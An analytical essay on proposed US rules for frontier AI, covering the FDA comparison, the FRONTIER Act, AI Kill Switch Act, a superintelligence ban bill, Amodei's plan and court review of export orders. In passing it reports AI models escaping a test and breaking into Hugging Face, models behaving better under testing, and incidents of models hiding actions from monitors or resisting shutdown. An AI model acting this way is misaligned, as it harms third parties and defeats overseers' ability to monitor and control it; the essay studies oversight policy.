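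The FDA can penalise a company that falls behind on required post-approval studies without good cause. But the agency has less leverage after approval, because the company is already selling the drug and withdrawing it may hurt patients who depend on it. Officials reviewing AI models would face a similar problem with any condition that a developer could put off meeting until after launch.

### What an FDA for AI would need

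The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Congress in 2023 that AI needed a regulator like the FDA, and others soon made similar proposals. *An FDA for AI?*, by the Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell (2024), examines whether the comparison holds. It defines *approval regulation* as a system in which a company must test a product and a regulator then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

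In this account, both parts are necessary because the power to refuse gives a company a reason to test more thoroughly, and the tests give the regulator a basis for refusing. Drug companies also make much of their profit from their newest products, so even a rich company needs the regulator's goodwill for its next product. The same is true of frontier developers, whose models go out of date much faster than drugs do.

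The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) supports this argument about incentives. It says large technology companies budget for fines as a cost, whereas a drug company that fails to satisfy the FDA cannot sell its drug. It also suggests that AI is opaque partly because nobody has made companies produce evidence about their systems. Much of what we know about drugs, by comparison, comes from studies that regulators demanded.

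Carpenter and Ezell then listed the conditions that make drug approval workable. Regulators can identify the product and the company behind it. They know which harms to look for and how to measure them. They can also see when a company is testing or selling a drug, partly because doctors, hospitals and insurers would notice an unapproved one. Carpenter and Ezell concluded that frontier AI did not yet meet several of these conditions, though it might later. Events in 2026 make it possible to check some of their doubts.

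#### Which version would officials approve?

A drug's active molecule stays the same after approval, so evidence from one patient is relevant to the next. Developers keep changing their models. Carpenter and Ezell point out that further training or new software built around a model can change how dangerous it is. Customers can make some of these changes too. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product.

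Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, which makes it hard to decide what an approval should cover. Approving the underlying model alone would not have covered what the government and Anthropic were arguing about. Approving the safeguards too might have required a new decision every time Anthropic adjusted a classifier, even to fix a newly discovered jailbreak.

The FDA has a partial solution for medical devices that contain software. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A similar plan could work for routine updates to an AI model's safeguards, but it would work less well for new training, since developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do afterwards. A CFIUS agreement handles change by placing continuing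 duties on the company instead of approving one version of a product.

#### What would count as passing?

Before a drug trial starts, the company and the FDA can agree on its *endpoint*, the result the trial will measure, such as survival after two years. They can then compare large groups of patients to calculate how likely the drug is to cause a known harm, such as liver damage.

Tests of frontier models are much less settled. Carpenter and Ezell warn that red-teamers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined, and compare this with the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk perhaps the most important obstacle to approval.

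This objection is weaker for hacking than for most other risks. Testers can check whether an attack works, and developers already publish scores for their models' hacking ability. But a score doesn't show how much harm a release would cause, which also depends on the safeguards, what attackers can do without the model and how quickly defenders repair their systems. A benchmark score could not have settled the dispute over Fable 5, which was mainly about how serious the jailbreak was.

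In some fields, the FDA approves most or all new drugs on *surrogate endpoints*, measurements such as tumour size that stand in for the outcomes patients care about. A hacking benchmark could similarly serve as a surrogate for the danger of cyberattacks. Medical researchers can check a surrogate against what later happens to patients, but nobody has a comparable record linking benchmark scores to damage from released models. Officials could begin to build one by requiring developers to report misuse after release, though the FDA's experience with late studies suggests that they would have to enforce the requirement.

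#### Can officials take a model back?

The FDA can remove a drug from the market if new dangers appear, so it can approve some drugs before it knows everything about them. A model that customers use over the internet is even easier to withdraw, as the shutdown of Fable 5 showed, although the developer cannot take back anything the model has already produced.

Nobody can recall an open model's weights after release. By the logic of drug approval, officials should therefore demand the most evidence for open models, but the US framework of August 2026 reportedly exempts them.

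Review at release may also come too late. A failed drug can sit on a shelf with little risk of misuse, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, but someone could steal the weights of an unreleased model. The developer's own use of the model can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator would have to approve large training runs, or even the operation of the data centres that host them.

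CFIUS offers a better precedent here than the FDA. Many of its usual conditions, such as restricted access, separate networks and site inspections, govern how a company protects valuable assets on its own premises. Officials could apply similar conditions to model weights long before release.

### Inspectors, delay and the advantage of size

A regulator also has to know whether companies are complying. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while AI developers' records of their own testing were inconsistent and incomplete. Even the FDA has struggled with this. Moore and Furberg, whom they cite, found that after five years, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 follow-up commitments for drugs approved in 2008.

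Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, which makes an inspector's job easier. Training also takes so much computing power that the data centre's owner could notice and report it. These advantages will shrink if better methods make training cheaper. A US regulator would also have no direct control over foreign developers, so Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters more for AI than for drugs.

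Opponents of approval worry more about delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a Substack essay, argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a medical treatment, because so much of the economy might use the model. It adds that large companies can pay for lawyers and survive a long wait, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers cannot.

Delay is a strong argument against copying the FDA's timetable, because a frontier model might no longer be at the frontier after a ten-month review. It is a weaker argument against requiring approval at all, since GPT-5.6 spent only 13 days in its limited preview. The concern that approval favours large companies is fair, but a regulator could reduce the problem by exempting less capable models. Private negotiation also favours companies that can send engineers to Washington and reach a cabinet secretary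 by phone.

The Cato Institute (2026) argued in July that the United States might already have an FDA for AI in practice. It complained about the models that the government had held back, saying that "no one knows what made them too dangerous to release" or what would make them safe enough. The government kept products from customers, as the FDA can, but unlike the FDA it had no published standard of evidence, no public review of the results and no procedure for appeal.

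Congress took decades to build those parts of drug regulation. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let officials inspect and remove drugs only after they had reached the market. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof that a drug works in 1962. Each change followed a crisis and drew on better methods of testing. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulation could develop the same way, with governments learning from lighter rules such as reporting duties before they try approval. They also acknowledge that if the worst harms from AI came before the stricter rules, recovery might be very hard.

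## Proposals for a US release-review law

Members of the U.S. Congress produced four plans for controlling frontier models between June and September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, added his own outline on 30 November. None had become law by early December. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. An earlier bill to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office lapsed at the end of the previous Congress.

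Democrats take control of both houses in January. Their leaders have joined calls for a bill on the dangers of AI, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in early June as a discussion draft for comment, without formally introducing it. ArcaMax reported that the draft was 269 pages long and would block state laws on AI development for three years. It would also write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils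 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI objected that the federal rules did not justify overriding the states.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes the rules on frontier models as the most important part of the draft for many companies. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and the four colleagues who had joined them in June introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) says they developed it as part of the larger project. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

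The sponsors narrowed the override of state law to outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace* says the narrower override would still displace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The essay also notes that the sponsors dropped the draft's whistleblower protections, which it calls the best part of the draft.

Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer's duties depend on its size:

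- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer that has also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years must register with the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit.
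- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also hire an *independent verification organisation* that Commerce has licensed. The organisation reports at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks.

This goes further than SB 53 in some ways. Verification covers models that a developer uses only internally, and developers must report a loss of control even if nobody gets hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face if its models were above the computing threshold.

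That threshold is a serious weakness, as it is in SB 53, because it may miss some of the most capable models. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the threshold but not lower it. The bill also lets a developer send its transparency report to Commerce and publish it later if it releases a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons. In a limited preview like GPT-5.6's, the public might therefore learn nothing about the risks until general release.

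None of these duties requires a developer to wait for permission. The government's power to stop a model is in section 8, on emergency orders.

### The bills side by side

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar released the text of a much broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Most of the last column is based on their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

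| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers action** | "Imminent catastrophic risk" from developing, deploying or internally using a model | A "covered incident" that has already happened, such as a model resisting shutdown | Any plan to deploy an advanced system; superintelligence is illegal |
| **Who decides** | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | A new cabinet-level AI department |
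| **Deadline** | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable | 5 days to answer a developer's petition; none for the order itself | None in the summary |
| **If the deadline passes** | The order lapses | The petition fails and the order stands | Development stays paused until the department has rules |
| **Possible conditions** | Suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use, for everyone or for certain users | Proportionate steps, from suspending an account to full shutdown | Remove dangerous capabilities; destroy superintelligent systems |
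| **How a developer can appeal** | Hearing at Commerce; federal district court in Washington after a final order | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days | None in the summary |

Other pending bills have had less attention. The Congressional Research Service says the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has been in a Senate committee since September 2025 and would set a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

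The July bills differ most in what happens when officials do nothing. If an official misses a deadline, the order lapses under the FRONTIER Act, whereas the developer's petition fails under the Kill Switch Act. Review before release raises the same choice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate every frontier model but cannot block one, and developers can go ahead if CAISI runs out of time. The institute objects that CAISI's staffing would limit how effective such a requirement could be. If models were instead refused by default, a short-staffed office would hold up safe models along with dangerous ones.

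### What section 8 would have changed in June

If the FRONTIER Act had been law on 12 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted against Fable 5, he could have issued a provisional order that day, but only after preliminarily determining that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, as mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage. A jailbreak that had exposed a few known software flaws would have been hard to fit into that definition.

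Lutnick would also have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. The order would have had to describe the danger, set out the criteria for lifting the restrictions and identify any fix that would be enough, whereas his actual letter gave no facts or criteria. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

Anthropic would then have had ten days to request a hearing, and Commerce would have had 30 days from the request to decide. At the hearing, Commerce would have had to share all the information it relied on and prove its case. One of Anthropic's main arguments, that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, might have carried less weight under the bill. The bill excludes risks from information that people can already get elsewhere, but it doesn't count other AI models as an alternative source, so GPT-5.5's ability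 to find the flaws would not have been enough for the exclusion.

The protection is much weaker in court. Judges could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. A provisional order as short as the export order on Fable 5 could therefore end without a court considering whether the secretary had followed the statute. The secretary would also choose the officer who ran the hearing.

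Under the bill's most unusual clause, any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through section 8. Any other action taken on that ground would be unenforceable, and a developer could sue over it. The clause responds directly to the use of export law in June, but officials could avoid it by giving another reason, such as foreign military intelligence, which Lutnick's letter cited. A developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

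Informal pressure is even harder to prevent. The clause covers "any action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a model, so a phone call might qualify. But making a request unenforceable changes little if the company would comply with an unenforceable request, as it did with GPT-5.6.

The Center for American Progress proposes a broader rule that would require disclosure and access to the courts whenever an administration restricts a model, "regardless of the authority used". The rule would also cover open models, and officials could not avoid it by relabelling a safety order as an export control. The Center also suggests letting Congress override a restriction, which neither July bill does. Congress could always pass a new law, but a faster override that bypassed the president would raise constitutional problems. The Center calls the two bills early attempts at the problem.

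### A power to switch models off

The AI Kill Switch Act is closer to a product recall than to a release review. It would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to suspend or shut down the system and report covered incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

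The bill defines a covered incident to include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It also includes any case in which a model hides an action from a monitoring system, however little harm results, so the requirement that orders be proportionate would matter a great deal. But a jailbreak that has not yet caused damage would probably not qualify, and officials could not have used the bill to hold back GPT-5.6 before its launch.

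The sponsors introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, as Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted. The bill might not cover that attack, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and the models had escaped from a test. Officials could argue that the attack is covered because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left. Adding a sentence to the bill on escapes from tests would settle the question.

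A shutdown order under the Kill Switch Act is harsher than a FRONTIER order because it has no expiry date. But the developer can get to court sooner, because it can go to the D.C. Circuit without waiting for a final order. A combined bill could take automatic expiry from FRONTIER and early court review from the Kill Switch Act.

### The case that review is too weak

Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new department had written rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

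They argue that developers are already losing control, so checking finished products comes too late. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office notes in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach. It adds that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay their work if safety fell behind, and accuses them of doing nothing meaningful to honour those promises. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, told the Associated Press that "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome on the current path.

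This objection is strong against review that begins shortly before launch, as it reportedly does under the US framework, but weaker against the FRONTIER Act, because the secretary could also suspend training or internal use. The remaining disagreement is over whether any safeguards could make superintelligence acceptable. Sanders and Casar think none could, while the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would weigh benefits against risks for every model.

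The ban is also hard to define. The definition in the summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Frontier models already outperform most people at many kinds of work, so a strict regulator could find that companies are already selling superintelligence. The alternative definition, a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is narrower. But officials could apply it only by testing what models can do, so even a ban would require much of the same evaluation as a review system.

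Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described it partly as a sign that Sanders believed there was an audience for much more aggressive policy.

### Amodei's plan

In 2025 Amodei was urging Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and risk-reduction plans, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. By June 2026 he had gone further and wanted mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wanted a government agency able to block or withdraw a model, and compared this to the technical inspections required for aircraft.

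At the same time, Anthropic published a detailed version, its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic 2026), which proposed covering models according to what they can do, with revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. This avoids the FRONTIER Act's dependence on a threshold of 10^26 operations, but someone has to test a model to know whether the law applies to it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that a federal law should override state laws only on the specific safety functions it covers.

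The November outline adds limits on the speed of development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles for legislation:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the laboratories, with access like an employee's.
4. A speed limit would prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people controlling the process. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.
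5. The government could block risky training, to keep the pace of progress manageable.

Under the third and fourth principles, evaluators would already know a model before its developer wanted to sell it, which most release reviews don't provide for. The wait would give them time to study the model before it influenced its successor. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. According to Michael Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), it also already observes a 14-day version of the wait. That is a real commitment, but the wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants for the whole industry.

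Amodei calls the plan an early outline, and it is not detailed enough to compare with the bills clause by clause. Legislators would still have to specify how to measure "much stronger", or a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

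### Would licensing protect the leading companies?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes a regulator that ends up serving the companies it is meant to control, often by keeping out their competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had already predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance, and Amodei (2026) acknowledged in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company faced such accusations.

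Other leading companies want more oversight too. Cappelletti names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI among those who disagree with Trump about it. Their position is consistent with Sacks's argument, because every established company gains if new ones cannot enter the market. Asking who would pay for each rule is more useful.

The FRONTIER Act's most expensive duties apply only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI, so they would do little to stop a start-up. They could still hurt a challenger that grew large enough to compete, since its rivals would by then have years of experience with the auditors. Contrary to Sacks's theory, Amodei's waiting period would mostly hold back whichever company had the strongest model and give the others time to catch up. Sacks's objection is strongest against the power to block a model, because a company that officials know and trust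 could get its models approved faster, and large companies have more chances to build that trust.

### Would it become a political tool?

In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Loesel (2026) argues that a government with the power to block a company's revenue can demand concessions. It might begin by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel cites China, where a light registration requirement grew into an approval system that enforces political values.

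Loesel's warning about concessions, written in May before the export order, has held up well. But Lutnick obtained commitments from Anthropic without any licensing law, so the lack of one is not much protection. A bill is better judged by how much discretion it leaves to politicians. The FRONTIER Act limits the reasons for an emergency order and requires evidence, which would make it difficult to issue one over a model's political slant. But the secretary alone makes the final decision. The secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the secretary appoints, but does not need that official's agreement.

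One way to reduce this risk is to separate the people who test models from the people who decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and judge models against it. It recommends giving the assessments to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each organisation does.

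These centres would be more independent of the industry than the FRONTIER Act's verification organisations, which developers hire, but less independent of the government, since the Pentagon would designate them. That might worry Anthropic, which has been fighting the Pentagon in court. A published assessment would help outsiders judge whether the evidence supported a decision, but much of the work would be classified.

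### The case for voluntary testing

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, and Kevin Frazier argued in May that CAISI could review models before release without a new law. As Loesel describes their proposal, developers would agree to share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. This would give the government time to find threats and coordinate a response through existing channels, without giving any official a veto.

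A voluntary programme has practical advantages. CAISI was already testing models, and voluntary tests can change as quickly as the models do. The main weakness is that a developer can decline to take part, or release a model after a bad result. The Congressional Research Service similarly describes Congress's choice as one between continued voluntary engagement and federal requirements for testing before release.

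The events of June showed that officials who could not veto a release under the testing programme could still use export controls. The head of the export bureau later mentioned those controls as a reason to cooperate. Developers therefore need legislation to protect their freedom to refuse voluntary testing. A version of the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause, broad enough to cover export orders, could provide that protection without creating a licensing office.

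## Legal authority, accountability and court review compared

The two July bills would require officials to give reasons for stopping a model and let the developer take them to court. Under current law, a developer's rights depend heavily on which legal power officials use, if any. The table compares the systems by what law authorises the decision, whether officials give reasons, who outside the executive sees those reasons, and who can challenge the result.

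| | Legal authority | Reasons | Who outside the executive sees them | Who can challenge the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5** | Export Control Reform Act, on a disputed reading | Legal citations but no facts | Anthropic, and the public once Bloomberg published the letter | Anthropic or its customers, on narrow grounds |
| **Request to limit GPT-5.6** | None cited | None published | OpenAI, as far as is known | OpenAI or a customer, if either could prove coercion |
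| **US framework of August 2026** | Executive Order 14409, which creates no licensing power | Unknown | Participating developers at most | Nobody, under the order alone |
| **Chinese filing** | Interim Measures of 2023 | Officials need not explain a refusal | Nobody by right | The provider, under general administrative law |
| **EU restriction on a model** | AI Act | Yes | The developer and, in a dispute, the EU courts | The developer |
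| **California penalty** | SB 53 | Yes, in a lawsuit | The court and normally the public | The developer, as defendant |
| **Foreign investment review (CFIUS)** | Defense Production Act, section 721 | Unclassified evidence before the president blocks a deal | The company; Congress, through reports and briefings | The company, on procedure but not on the president's final decision |
| **Refusal of a new drug** | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Yes | The company | The company, in a federal appeals court |

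Published rules do not guarantee a fair hearing. A Chinese company knows in advance the pass rate its model must meet, but officials can turn it down without explaining why. The EU gives developers more protection because its treaties require the Commission to state reasons for a formal decision and let the developer ask a court to annul it. But a developer that gives way in private talks with the Commission has no formal decision to challenge in court.

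### What export law leaves for a court

Someone who thinks a US agency has acted unlawfully usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. Courts can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious" or contrary to law. They check whether the agency considered the important parts of the problem and whether its explanation fits its evidence. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would have been hard to defend under this standard.

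Section 4821(a) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts most export decisions from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. The exceptions concern penalties, so a company can demand a hearing if Commerce wants to fine it for breaking an order, but not when Commerce issues the order. The National Academies noted that the export law of 1979 already had such an exemption, alone among the major export control statutes.

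The exemption does not mention the Constitution. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims even though Congress had ruled out ordinary review of the dismissal. It held that Congress must speak clearly if it wants to keep such claims out of court. A developer under an export order should therefore still be able to bring these:

- **Due process.** The developer can argue, as Ralls did, that officials took away its property or liberty without a fair hearing. In an emergency, a court may accept a hearing after the order instead of before it.
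- **Free speech.** The order may restrict speech, or officials may have issued it to punish speech.
- **Equal protection.** The developer can argue that officials singled it out without any rational basis. Courts accept almost any plausible reason, and Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks to AI regulation, consider this an unlikely ground for challenging limits on release.

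A developer can also argue that an official acted *ultra vires*, meaning outside the powers Congress granted. This is much harder to prove than a misreading of the law. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that the export act did not allow Commerce to restrict it over human rights. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the restrictions because the company had not shown a clear enough violation.

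Anthropic would have had one promising argument of this kind, that Commerce skipped the interagency process set out in one of the statutes Lutnick cited. But he also cited a regulation on foreign military intelligence. If a court accepted that regulation as sufficient on its own, the missing process would not matter.

### Why a licensing scheme probably needs Congress

Under the *major questions doctrine*, a court expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency uses a general or little-used law to decide a matter of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), rejecting a plan to move electricity generation away from coal because the EPA had based the plan on a vague and seldom-used part of the Clean Air Act.

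A rule requiring a licence to release a frontier model would have much the same weakness. It would govern one of the largest industries in the country, and Congress has considered several such schemes without passing one. If Commerce relied on export law, it would be using a statute about technology going abroad to control sales to Americans. Mark and Scher conclude that an approval system would need new legislation. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, an essay on Executive Order 14409, predicts that courts would immediately block a permit system that lacked a plausible statutory basis. On this view, the order is voluntary partly because the president could not have made it mandatory.

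The administration's best reply to a challenge under the major questions doctrine is to invoke national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had never applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. In February 2026 the Court ruled that an emergency-powers law did not authorise Trump's tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. So a court might let Commerce read its export powers broadly.

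The major questions doctrine is also a much smaller obstacle to a letter about one company's models than to a general rule. A judge may not regard a short-lived order that names two products as a major question, even if every other developer changes its plans because of it. This gives officials a legal reason to proceed case by case, and they can build something close to a licensing system through individual orders and requests, none of which looks important enough to need a new law.

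### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

Congress could satisfy the major questions doctrine with one clear sentence in a statute, but no statute can override the First Amendment. Courts presume that a *prior restraint*, a government order that stops speech before it happens, is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. If releasing a model is speech, requiring government permission first looks like a prior restraint.

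Courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model is protected speech. The closest precedent is a 1990s case about export licences, in which the government told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. He won in the district court and before a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco, which treated source code as expression because programmers read it to exchange ideas. The panel did not extend this to object code, which only gives a machine instructions. The panel's ruling is not binding, because the full court withdrew it for rehearing and the government then relaxed its rules.

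Mark and Scher apply the same distinction to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write but not a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their ideas. They also expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to produce, but not to grant the model speech rights of its own.

A developer could answer that training is editorial work, because the company decides what its model says and how. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about social media feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Users may also have a right to receive what the model writes. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech. The judge did allow the chatbot's maker to rely on its users' rights.

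Even if a model is partly speech, officials can regulate its functions more easily than the content of its answers. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that a program for copying DVDs was expressive but upheld a ban on posting it, because the ban targeted the copying. A court would probably treat an order to block a model that can break into computer networks similarly. It would not treat an order to change a model's political answers that way, and it should be very hostile to such an order.

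The purpose of a restriction also affects how much procedure the government owes. When officials license films or similar material, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) requires them to decide quickly and, if they want to refuse a license, to go to court themselves and prove their case. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat approval of AI models as such an administrative restraint and to allow it if the safeguards are good enough. The export order had none of the *Freedman* safeguards, and the known parts of the August framework include only a 30-day target.

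Restrictions on research are harder to justify. Mark and Scher would treat them as a classic prior restraint, which is lawful only when the threat is direct, immediate and irreparable. If the National Security Agency turned its reported request for a pause in cryptography research into an order against publishing results, the order would face this stricter test.

Existing export rules give open models some protection even without a constitutional ruling. Harvard Law Review compares the exemption for published software with the one for "informational materials" in sanctions law, and traces both to the principle of free access to information. That protection should help a developer that posts its weights for anyone to download more than it would help Anthropic, whose customers never receive a copy of the model.

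### When a request becomes coercion

Two Supreme Court cases set First Amendment limits on how officials may pressure private companies. Officials may ask a company for something, argue with it and criticise it in public, but they may not use threats to make it suppress speech for them.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone. But in its letters it thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating and mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and a police officer visited to see what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped selling the books. The Court observed that "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" and called this unlawful censorship.

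In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had privately offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. It asked whether a reasonable person would understand her conduct, in context, as a threat of government action to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's words and tone, their power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

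Under this test, the request to OpenAI is suspicious but not clearly unlawful. Lutnick had power over the company, and his reported warning to Sam Altman came soon after the export order, but nobody has reported that he named a penalty. OpenAI would also have to show that officials were suppressing speech, and whether a model counts as speech is unsettled.

In both Supreme Court cases, the companies that gave in to officials did not sue. Publishers brought *Bantam Books*, and the NRA brought *Vullo*. An AI developer that has agreed to a request has called its decision voluntary, and it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. GPT-5.6 was also on general sale long before a court could have ruled, so OpenAI had little to gain by suing.

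Customers have less reason than developers to keep officials happy, but they would find it harder to prove that the government caused their harm. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a case about federal pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not show that the pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts. A business left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have the same difficulty, since OpenAI had thought it might stage the release anyway.

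### Rewarding allies and punishing critics

Critics worry that officials with this much freedom will use it for politics. The government buys from AI developers, investigates them, and quarrels publicly with some of them. If it also sets release terms one company at a time, under criteria nobody else can read, it can go easy on a friendly company or delay one that has criticized it, and cite security in both cases. Outsiders couldn't detect the unequal treatment because they can't compare the terms.

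The Just Security essay describes a "Chokepoint State", in which officials control access to something everyone needs and use that control to reward allies and punish enemies. It cites a law firm that, within a day of the order, advised companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that some developers made sizable donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

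Companies may also change their behaviour even if no official does anything improper. If an executive thinks that voicing criticism could delay the next model, staying quiet is an easy precaution.

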